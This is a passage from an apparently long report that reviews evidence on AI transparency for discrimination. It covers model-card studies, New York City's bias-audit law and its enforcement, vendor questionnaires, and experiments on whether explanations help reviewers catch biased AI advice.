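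Translating internal activity into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe in words the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at a given point. They trained a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though the team found that descriptions became more informative as it went on. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

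Some researchers think full understanding may be possible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled. They could interpret almost none of the individual units in the last layer of one much-studied image model. He reports that with later design improvements, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. Even if it holds for language models, knowing what each unit responds to is still far from knowing why candidate 112 ranked below candidate 40.

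The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained included traits that a model had inferred about the user from context, such as gender and occupation, which is directly relevant to discrimination. If an employer deleted names and pronouns from every CV, a tool like this might still show that the model had inferred which candidates were women. That would be much better evidence of a proxy for gender than any list of inputs, but it wouldn't show that the inference affected the ranking, since a model can represent a fact without using it. To find that out, the employer would have to compare how the model ranks men and women with similar qualifications.

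## Studies of published documentation and of compliance

Developers rarely publish comparisons of how a model treats similarly qualified people from different groups. Researchers have read thousands of model cards, vendor questionnaires and audit reports, and found that most cards explain how developers built a model but give little information about whom it fails. New York City requires employers to publish results by group, but very few have done so, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the others are breaking the law.

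### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and can add a card to each one. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues counted 74,970 models there on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The team's software searched each card for keywords to determine which sections the developer had filled in.

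| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they had trained a model than how well it worked. Popular models had more complete cards, but more than half of the top 100 had no evaluation section.

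When the team sorted the sentences in the evaluation sections by topic, only 27% of the sections, or about 4% of all the cards, discussed results, although this method could miss figures in tables. The results were usually averages over a whole test set, which can hide a gap between groups like the one in the hypothetical lender's model.

Many of the limitations sections were also vague. Among the top 100 cards, 89% contained disclaimers, such as a warning against production use. Some developers wrote that their model might have inherited biases from the older model it was built on, which is probably true but leaves out which groups are affected and how badly.

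Most model card sections were becoming less common, but those on training and environmental impact were becoming more common. About 85% of the environmental sections came from tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. Software for building credit models could report error rates by group in the same way, so the rates would appear unless developers deleted them. But the software would need data on each applicant's group, which lenders often don't record.

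Liang and colleagues also tested whether better model cards affect downloads. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards it left alone.

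In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. The team suggested that Thanksgiving might have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but it fell within the three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison group should have corrected for most of the holiday's effect.

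The evidence on whether model cards attract users is mixed. Downloads are a poor measure of whether a card helps people choose well, because a card that accurately describes a bad model should reduce its downloads.

### Later samples of cards

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated 100 Hugging Face model cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. About 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. The share covering evaluation is about six times the 2022 figure, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the teams chose their samples differently and Mamirov and colleagues also counted brief mentions.

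They also found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A bank examiner comparing several suppliers' cards might have trouble finding the same information in each one.

The team then had three language models score the public documentation for 50 AI models. Some of the largest developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI, scored about 80%, while smaller ones scored between 40% and 65%. But fairness and bias tests count for only 3 points out of 100, compared with 20 for risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, so a developer could leave out all fairness and bias results and still score 97. This weighting may suit a general-purpose chatbot, but a lender or an employer would learn very little about discrimination from a high score.

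Mamirov and colleagues looked only at what outsiders could find online. By their account, the May 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates the developers of large general-purpose models, relied on information the developers supplied directly. That approach can give more detail but also make a company look more open than it is to outsiders. Both projects measure how much developers disclose, so a false statement could earn as many points as a true one.

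*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten model cards against 43 requirements, compiled mostly from guidelines on AI ethics. Earlier researchers had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models popular in early 2025. Mitchell and colleagues' original template covers 20 of the requirements. The five praised cards together covered only 13, and the five popular ones together covered 11.

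Four of the requirements concern fairness. Developers should explain how they involved affected people and how they looked for bias in the data, during training and in the output. The team judged that none of the ten cards met any of the four. Almost all the praised cards mentioned possible biases, but without details of how the developers had tested for them. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and one researcher did most of the coding in each round. But half the cards were supposed to be good examples, so the sample should have made developers look better than usual.

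In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models draft documentation for 2,541 models and datasets from the associated papers, code and Hugging Face pages. The drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained so little about them. Tests of other language models on the same task showed a trade-off between filling in more fields and staying faithful to the source. Automated drafting won't fix incomplete documentation on its own, because if a developer never tested how its model performs for different groups, a language model can only leave that field empty or make something up.

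Most of these samples consist of general-purpose models for language, images or speech. Their developers often don't know who will use them or for what, so they have some excuse for not testing on loan applicants. The company that sells the hypothetical lender its scoring model has no such excuse, but it might never publish its card.

### What New York City makes employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is a good test of whether compulsion works better. It covers automated tools that score, rank or classify candidates for jobs or promotions. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool must:

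- have an independent auditor test it every year;
- post a summary of the results on its website;
- notify applicants that it uses the tool.

The summary must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

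The law makes the main evidence of disparate impact public, which neither the EU's AI Act nor Colorado's law clearly does. But it doesn't require error rates, so readers can't tell how often a tool rejects qualified people. It also leaves out age and disability. And it sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.30 complies as long as it publishes that ratio.

Supporters hoped that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would then choose fairer tools. But employers don't generally have to offer a human alternative, so an applicant who dislikes a tool's figures may have to give up on the job. She also can't compare them with figures for human recruiters, because no law requires such figures.

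The weakest part of the law is its definition of a covered tool. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same screening model. The first gives the model's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, so it has to publish an audit. The second reverses the weights and doesn't have to publish one, although the score could still decide many close cases. Outsiders can't see these weights, and the employer decides whether the law applies.

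### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants as a job seeker would. The students looked at 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired recent Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' finds and contacting employers, the team had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Eleven employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

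The searches frustrated the students, who often found nothing even after clicking through well over a dozen pages. Some employers put their audits in a footer, an FAQ or a downloadable file, among privacy notices and diversity reports. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 267 employers used covered tools, so the 14 audits don't establish that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The compliance rate would be 5% if all 267 used such tools and 70% if only 20 did.

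When an employer's website lacks the documents, an outsider can't easily tell why. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons, some of them lawful. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may notify applicants by email. It may also be waiting for an auditor, be unaware of the law, have posted the documents somewhere obscure, or be withholding an audit because it dislikes the results.

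Of the 26 employers that replied to the team, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Whether that helps or hurts applicants depends on whether the tools were fairer than the recruiters who replaced them.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Fines for a single continuing violation would total at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.60 could help someone bring one. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then decided not to publish them. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although they couldn't determine why.

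Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports that the team collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. Auditors in the companion study, however, thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Employers may mainly publish favourable audits, which would help explain the difference, though the auditors' clients may not be typical either.

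### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find between July 2023 and November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law would not cover all such software.

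In this larger sample, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The earlier figure of nine in 386 counted individual ratios, not audits. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each independently has a 3% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone, and some of the groups in those comparisons are small enough for chance to matter.

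Missing data could change many of the results. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what would happen if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

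Suppose an employer selects 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and half of the most favoured group. The reported impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not give their race and all belonged to the first group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 30% (none of them selected) to 63% (all selected), and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants instead resembled the known ones in race and sex, but a reported ratio just above 0.8 is still much weaker evidence than it appears.

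An auditor may use "test data" in place of data from real applicants when there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports did. In some cases, the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group about the same chance of passing, so with enough simulated applicants the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the real tool treats people. The resulting report can include every required number without providing any information about discrimination.

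Audits based on real applicants can also mislead. The law lets employers pool data from several companies that use the same tool, so an employer's report might contain little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. If those employers chose different cut-offs, the shared figures couldn't show how each treated its own applicants.

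The median rule has a similar problem. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 500 from each group score above the median. An accurate audit that follows the rule would report an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 150 of them come from the first group, the interview rates are 15% and 5%, a ratio of 0.33, which the audit would not show.

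Readers also can't easily follow a tool over time. Of the 25 reports from 2023, the team could match only 13 with a report from 2024, and some organisations replaced the old report at the same web address. The date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires, was missing from 86% of the audits. Without that date or a version number, a better ratio in the second year could mean that the vendor fixed the tool or just that the auditor used different data.

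Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send audits to the enforcement agency, which should publish them in a permanent central collection. This would save researchers hundreds of hours and stop employers from replacing old results without notice, but an employer that believed the law didn't apply to it still wouldn't send an audit. The city could address this by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one. Both employers in the earlier example would start with the same duties under Colorado's presumption that a reviewed score influenced the decision.

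### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and found some of its compliance reviews inaccurate. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and that the department promised changes. DCI has a stake in this because it conducts bias audits, including the ones with the apparently identical results.

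According to Employsome, an employment website, the department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas state auditors found at least 17. These figures are secondhand, and the 32 companies may not be typical of the city's employers. But if the figures are roughly right, part of the problem was that the department didn't look carefully enough. Some violations are visible from outside, for instance when an employer announces that it uses a covered tool but has posted no audit.

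According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits. Complaints are unlikely to solve this problem, because applicants normally learn about a tool from the employer's notice. An employer that sends no notice and posts no audit therefore gives them less reason to complain than one that partly complies. People who do complain may not reach the right office. Employsome reports that the city's 311 line misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls.

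### Public registers and vendors' questionnaires

Governments also publish lists of the algorithms they use. Under another New York City law, Local Law 35, city agencies report their tools every year. A city spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the March 2026 report included a record number of tools. But the city relies on each agency to report its own, so a longer list could mean that agencies are using more algorithms or that they are reporting them more fully. Readers of the register also can't tell whether an agency with no listed tool for detecting benefit fraud doesn't have one or left it out.

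Public agencies buy many of their AI systems from private vendors, and they can report only what they know about them. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 US public-sector organisations, asks vendors to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions and keeps a searchable registry of the answers. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed the 39 FactSheets submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers on a three-point scale and settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

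Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 receiving the top score. On training data, 22 received the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one reported no performance results, though 18 of those named or alluded to a performance measure. Others gave a figure that nobody could check, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. One answered the question about performance with the time its product would save on writing reports, which does not show whether the reports are correct.

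The FactSheet's public format may encourage this. Vendors complete it partly to join the coalition and attract customers, and one told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. A vendor that reported a high error rate for one group would also be showing it to competitors and critics.

The coalition mainly reviews whether FactSheets are complete and leaves each agency to judge the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues didn't test the products either, so a vendor that invented detailed test results could have scored higher than one that honestly reported having none. All studies that score model cards share this weakness, because scoring a card can't establish whether its completed fields are true. These studies can still identify empty fields, and an empty field is often enough to rule out a document as evidence about discrimination.

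The interviews are helpful because reading documents can't show whether anyone uses them. Some officials wanted evidence about training data because they worried about harm to women and people of colour. Another cared only whether the AI solved the agency's problem, not how it worked. Several people valued the FactSheet mainly as a way to start a conversation. One official said that a vendor had answered more openly because it knew the agency wasn't trying to catch it out.

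An incomplete answer can still be useful in such a conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed algorithmic bias through mandatory human review. An agency could ask who does the review, how often they overrule the system, and whether anyone has ever compared the results for different groups. Kuehnert and colleagues, who volunteered with the coalition during the research, think FactSheets work better as a starting point for such questions than as an assessment. With only ten officials interviewed, it's hard to know how often agencies ask such questions, or whether a bad answer ever stops a purchase.

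## Experiments on whether documentation and explanations help people catch errors and bias

Even when a document or explanation is true, its reader still has to notice what is wrong with the model or the decision. For the hypothetical lender, that reader could be the loan officer who reviews scores from 50 to 59, the employee who reconsiders a refusal under Colorado's law, or the team that chose the software. Researchers have tested versions of this task by showing people AI advice, some of it wrong, and counting how often they reject it. In most of the experiments below, explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong, and in some they made people accept more of both.

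### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI advice that people follow. Under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. An explanation can lower one and raise the other. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, 80 of them right and 20 wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
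| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 82 |

With explanations, the officer makes six more correct decisions but misses 14 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 8. If most of those mistakes are refusals of creditworthy people in one group, the explanations have made things worse for that group, but they would still look like a success in a study that measured only accuracy.

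The gain in accuracy also depends on the model being right most of the time. If only 50 of the 100 recommendations were right and the officer's habits stayed the same, the officer would make 70 correct decisions without explanations and about 63 with them.

An experiment has to include some wrong AI advice to test whether explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their accuracy.

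### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues used wrong advice from a biased model to test whether clinicians who saw the model's reasoning would notice the bias. The US Food and Drug Administration had called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians could review it, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

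The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without help and then six with an AI model's ratings. Three of those six sets of ratings came from a standard model and three from models the team had deliberately biased.

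About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia, and its heatmap could highlight low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to the diagnosis. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought such explanations were obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

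Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it, and heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. But even at the top of the range, clinicians with a biased model and its heatmaps would have done worse than clinicians with no AI. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss from the biased ratings was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

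This was a web survey, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The clinicians were also younger than average, with a median age of 34. They saw only three patients with biased ratings, so they had little chance to notice a pattern that hospital staff might eventually see across many patients. But half of the AI ratings came from biased models, and people may be less alert in a hospital where bad advice is rarer.

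A smaller study of experts found that adding heatmaps to generally good AI advice made little difference to accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant.

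### Results across many tasks

Some earlier enthusiasm for explanations came from experiments whose conditions favored them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that previous studies had found a benefit from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the person working with the AI. In that situation, people improve just by following the AI more often.

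Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three datasets. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The loan officer's table shows the same pattern, except that the odds there favoured accepting the recommendation.

Interpretable models don't necessarily help people catch errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) varied the number of inputs to a model and whether participants could see its internals. It measured how well participants could predict the model's output, how far they departed from it, and whether they detected the model's errors. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, list this work among several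 studies in which explanations made people worse at relying on AI only when it was right. These results don't refute Cynthia Rudin's case for interpretable models, which rests mainly on people seeing a faithful account of the model, but they suggest that such an account won't necessarily make a loan officer better at correcting the model.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to put different tasks on the same scale. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

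The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right 69% of the time. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI. If so, a lender whose model predicts repayment better than its loan officers do shouldn't expect much from their review, even though that is when lenders are most likely to buy a model.

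Most of those experiments predate today's language models, which can explain themselves in ordinary sentences. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, updates the analysis for generative AI. They had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, and by late October the agents had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

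This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That is the best sign here that newer systems may give more useful explanations, but it is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors. The comparison is between separate experiments with different tasks and participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe it as exploratory. People could also have gained more just by accepting more good advice, as the loan officer did in the table. The researchers also checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the agents' work.

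In a few experiments, explanations did help people reject wrong advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports*, lay readers whose first answer was wrong sometimes switched to the right one after seeing the explanation for a prediction that was also wrong. The researchers think the explanations led people to reflect on their own judgment. People wouldn't need to trust the model to benefit this way, but they would need time to think again, which a loan officer with a long queue may not have.

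### When the bias is visible and when it is not

An explanation that names a protected trait gives a reviewer an obvious reason to object. Schoeffer and colleagues tested explanations that don't name one. They asked 600 people recruited online to read short biographies and decide, with help from an AI, whether each one described a professor or a teacher, a task related to screening job candidates. The AI tended to make stereotypical mistakes, taking male teachers for professors and female professors for teachers.

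One group of participants saw no explanations. The other two groups saw highlights of the words that most influenced the AI's recommendations. In one group, the AI relied on gendered words, and in the other, a different model relied on words relevant to the job. The two models gave identical recommendations, so neither was fairer than the other.

Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer, but average accuracy was 57% to 59% in all three groups, with no significant differences. Explanations changed which recommendations people rejected. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered words than when they saw job-related ones, but those extra overrides were no more accurate.

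Without explanations, participants mistook 59% of the male teachers for professors but only 40% of the female teachers. Explanations that highlighted gendered words narrowed that gap because participants then classified more women as professors, whether or not they were. Explanations that highlighted job-related words widened it. A lender or employer could get these more reassuring job-related explanations by removing gendered words from the model's vocabulary, even if its recommendations stayed the same.

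Goyal, Baumler and colleagues ran a similar test on lending in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They added either the applicant's gender or a university to real applications from Prosper, a lending website. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so the university was a proxy for gender. The AI predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time, an impact ratio of 0.67. The 350 participants, who were not lending professionals, judged ten applications, then another ten after receiving further information.

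Some participants saw a chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant. People were more likely to recognise that the AI was unfair when the chart included gender, but not when it included the university instead. In both cases, people who saw charts approved fewer women than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Some adopted the model's bias against women's colleges. One explained a negative prediction by writing that the applicant "didn't go to a good college."

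Goyal and colleagues think explanations may have helped people rationalise the AI's unfair predictions. People working with the AI still consistently treated men and women more equally than the AI did alone, but the explanations reduced that advantage.

### Telling reviewers about the bias

Between the two sets of applications, Goyal and colleagues told participants about the four-fifths rule and that the AI had failed it. A model card that reported the impact ratio would give a loan officer much the same information. When participants saw no explanations, this disclosure had no significant effect on how fair they thought the AI was or on whom they approved.

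Some participants in the university condition also learned which colleges were associated with women. They became more likely to call the AI unfair, but those who didn't see explanations didn't treat men and women significantly more equally. Among those who did, learning about the bias increased approvals of women, but this mostly reversed the harm the explanations had done. Participants given both explanations and disclosures were better at recognising the bias than those given neither, but their decisions weren't significantly better.

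One reason may be that the reviewers saw applicants one at a time. A reviewer who knows that the model approves too few women still has to decide which of the rejected women to approve. A card reporting that the model rejects 20% of creditworthy applicants in one group wouldn't identify those applicants. Some participants also trusted the AI despite the warning, including one who wrote that if it was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to."

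A newer experiment appears more encouraging. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 lay people in the US to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. Participants decided on their own, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's racial bias and the inputs responsible for it. For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap between the shares of black and white candidates denied parole, regardless of which group was denied more often. The average gap shrank from 27 percentage points to 14.

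The trouble is that participants made 8 decisions on their own, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts. With only four candidates of each race, a single decision changes the gap by 25 points, so even an unbiased person will usually produce a large gap by chance. For someone who decided every case by tossing a coin, the expected gap with m candidates of each race is

expected gap = (2m)! ÷ [(m!)² × 2^(2m)]

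| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported racial gap | Gap expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With AI recommendations | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With recommendations and bias charts | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues concluded from a prior simulation that the different numbers of decisions would not distort the results. But coin tosses would produce almost exactly the reported gaps, so the decline is poor evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Participants weren't choosing at random, but their accuracy was only about 60%. The charts also came from a random-number generator, so the AI had no real bias to catch. Agreement with its recommendations fell only from 59% to 57%, which was not statistically significant.

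### What people do with model cards

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, watched people use model cards. They first showed paper designs for an interactive card to ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. They then tested a working version on 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no formal training in machine learning. Several of the analysts worked in finance. Each analyst began with a standard card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and talked through what they were looking for.

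After reading the standard card, almost half the analysts could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted text into categories but could not say which, and one mistook the name of a dataset for the name of the model. The developers had adapted the model from an earlier one, so the analysts had to read two cards, which caused part of the confusion. Someone buying a hiring tool built on a general-purpose language model could easily face the same problem.

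The analysts then tried an interactive card, which let them enter their own sentences, compare the model's performance on different groups, and record disagreement with a prediction. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. They could test the model on examples from their own work instead of relying on the developer's claims. One said such a card would be most useful for ruling out unsuitable models, which purchasing teams need to do.

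The design of the tables mattered too. One expert thought the model performed well for one group, then changed their mind after noticing how few examples the figure was based on. The team's interactive card included a warning about small groups.

The interactive card was less successful at drawing attention to discrimination. It included test sentences about sensitive traits, but only four analysts thought such features could prompt discussion of ethical problems. One took "bias" to mean a statistical fault rather than discrimination. Two others worried that more guidance about ethics and safety could give users a false sense of security.

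Crisan and colleagues' study is better evidence about comprehension than about catching errors, because they did not plant a fault in either card and count who found it. The analysts also saw the standard card first, then a demonstration of the researchers' own design, which could have made them view the second more favourably. Still, a person who can't tell what a model does is unlikely to notice that someone is using it for the wrong purpose.

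### From experiments to real deployers

The experiments on bias differ in ways that affect how well they apply to a lender or an employer:

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong advice | Visibility of the protected trait | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | From deliberately biased models | Age, through signs such as bone density | No significant protection from the biased models |
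| Schoeffer and colleagues | 600 lay people | Followed gender stereotypes | Gendered words highlighted for one group only | Gender gaps narrowed with gendered words and widened with job-related ones |
| Goyal and colleagues | 350 lay people | Biased against women | Gender for some, a proxy for others | Fewer approvals of women in both cases |
| Daish and colleagues | 48 lay people | Half of all recommendations | Race and sex in every profile | No clear effect once chance is considered |

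Most participants were lay people with little at stake, whereas loan officers have training, know their products and may have to defend their decisions to a manager. But the clinicians had years of training and still followed the biased models, so professional knowledge doesn't seem to be a reliable safeguard.

Experience may not help loan officers much either, because they never find out which refused applicants would have repaid. An officer could follow a model's wrongful refusals for years without any sign of a mistake. In some of these experiments, half the advice was wrong or came from a biased model. A lender's model is probably right much more often, so officers have less reason to check its advice.

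The participants were also limited to accepting or rejecting a recommendation about one person. They could not compare thousands of decisions, rerun the model with different inputs or refuse to buy it. A purchasing team or bank examiner may be able to do all three. None of the experiments in the table tested people in those roles, so the poor results for individual reviewers don't show that regulators would do equally badly with technical documentation.

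A trial with bank examiners could use the hypothetical lender's model card. Researchers would give each examiner the files for several credit models, some of which refuse creditworthy applicants from one group much more often than those from another. Some files, chosen at random, would include a table of refusal rates by group, others would include only the overall averages, and some would also give access to the model. The researchers could then count how many examiners found the difference between groups, how many raised false alarms about the other models, and how many asked for the missing table.

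## Experiments and surveys on public trust

Loan officers use explanations to check decisions, while rejected applicants use them to find out why they were turned down and whether the lender treated them fairly. In experiments on public trust, explaining a decision often makes people trust it more, but disclosing only that someone used AI tends to make people trust that person less. These results don't show whether people end up trusting the organisations that deserve their trust.

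### Trust and trustworthiness

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament in London, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues for more trust in the trustworthy but not in the untrustworthy, or "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", rather than more trust in general. People who placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. Similarly, a well-written letter can lead a loan applicant to trust a lender more without making the lender more trustworthy.

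Suppose one lender approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group. Many people in group B still distrust it because other lenders treated their parents badly, so they borrow elsewhere at higher rates. They would benefit from trusting it more. Now suppose a second lender wrongly refuses creditworthy applicants in group B four times as often as those in group A, but can truthfully report 92% accuracy in its model card. Anyone in group B who finds that figure reassuring is worse off, because she is less likely to complain or try another lender.

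Researchers could show people different cards for these two lenders and ask whether they trust each one. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What people see | Trust the fair lender | Trust the discriminatory lender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 50% | 45% | 47.5% |
| Card with overall accuracy only | 65% | 60% | 62.5% |
| Card with wrongful refusals by group | 60% | 25% | 42.5% |

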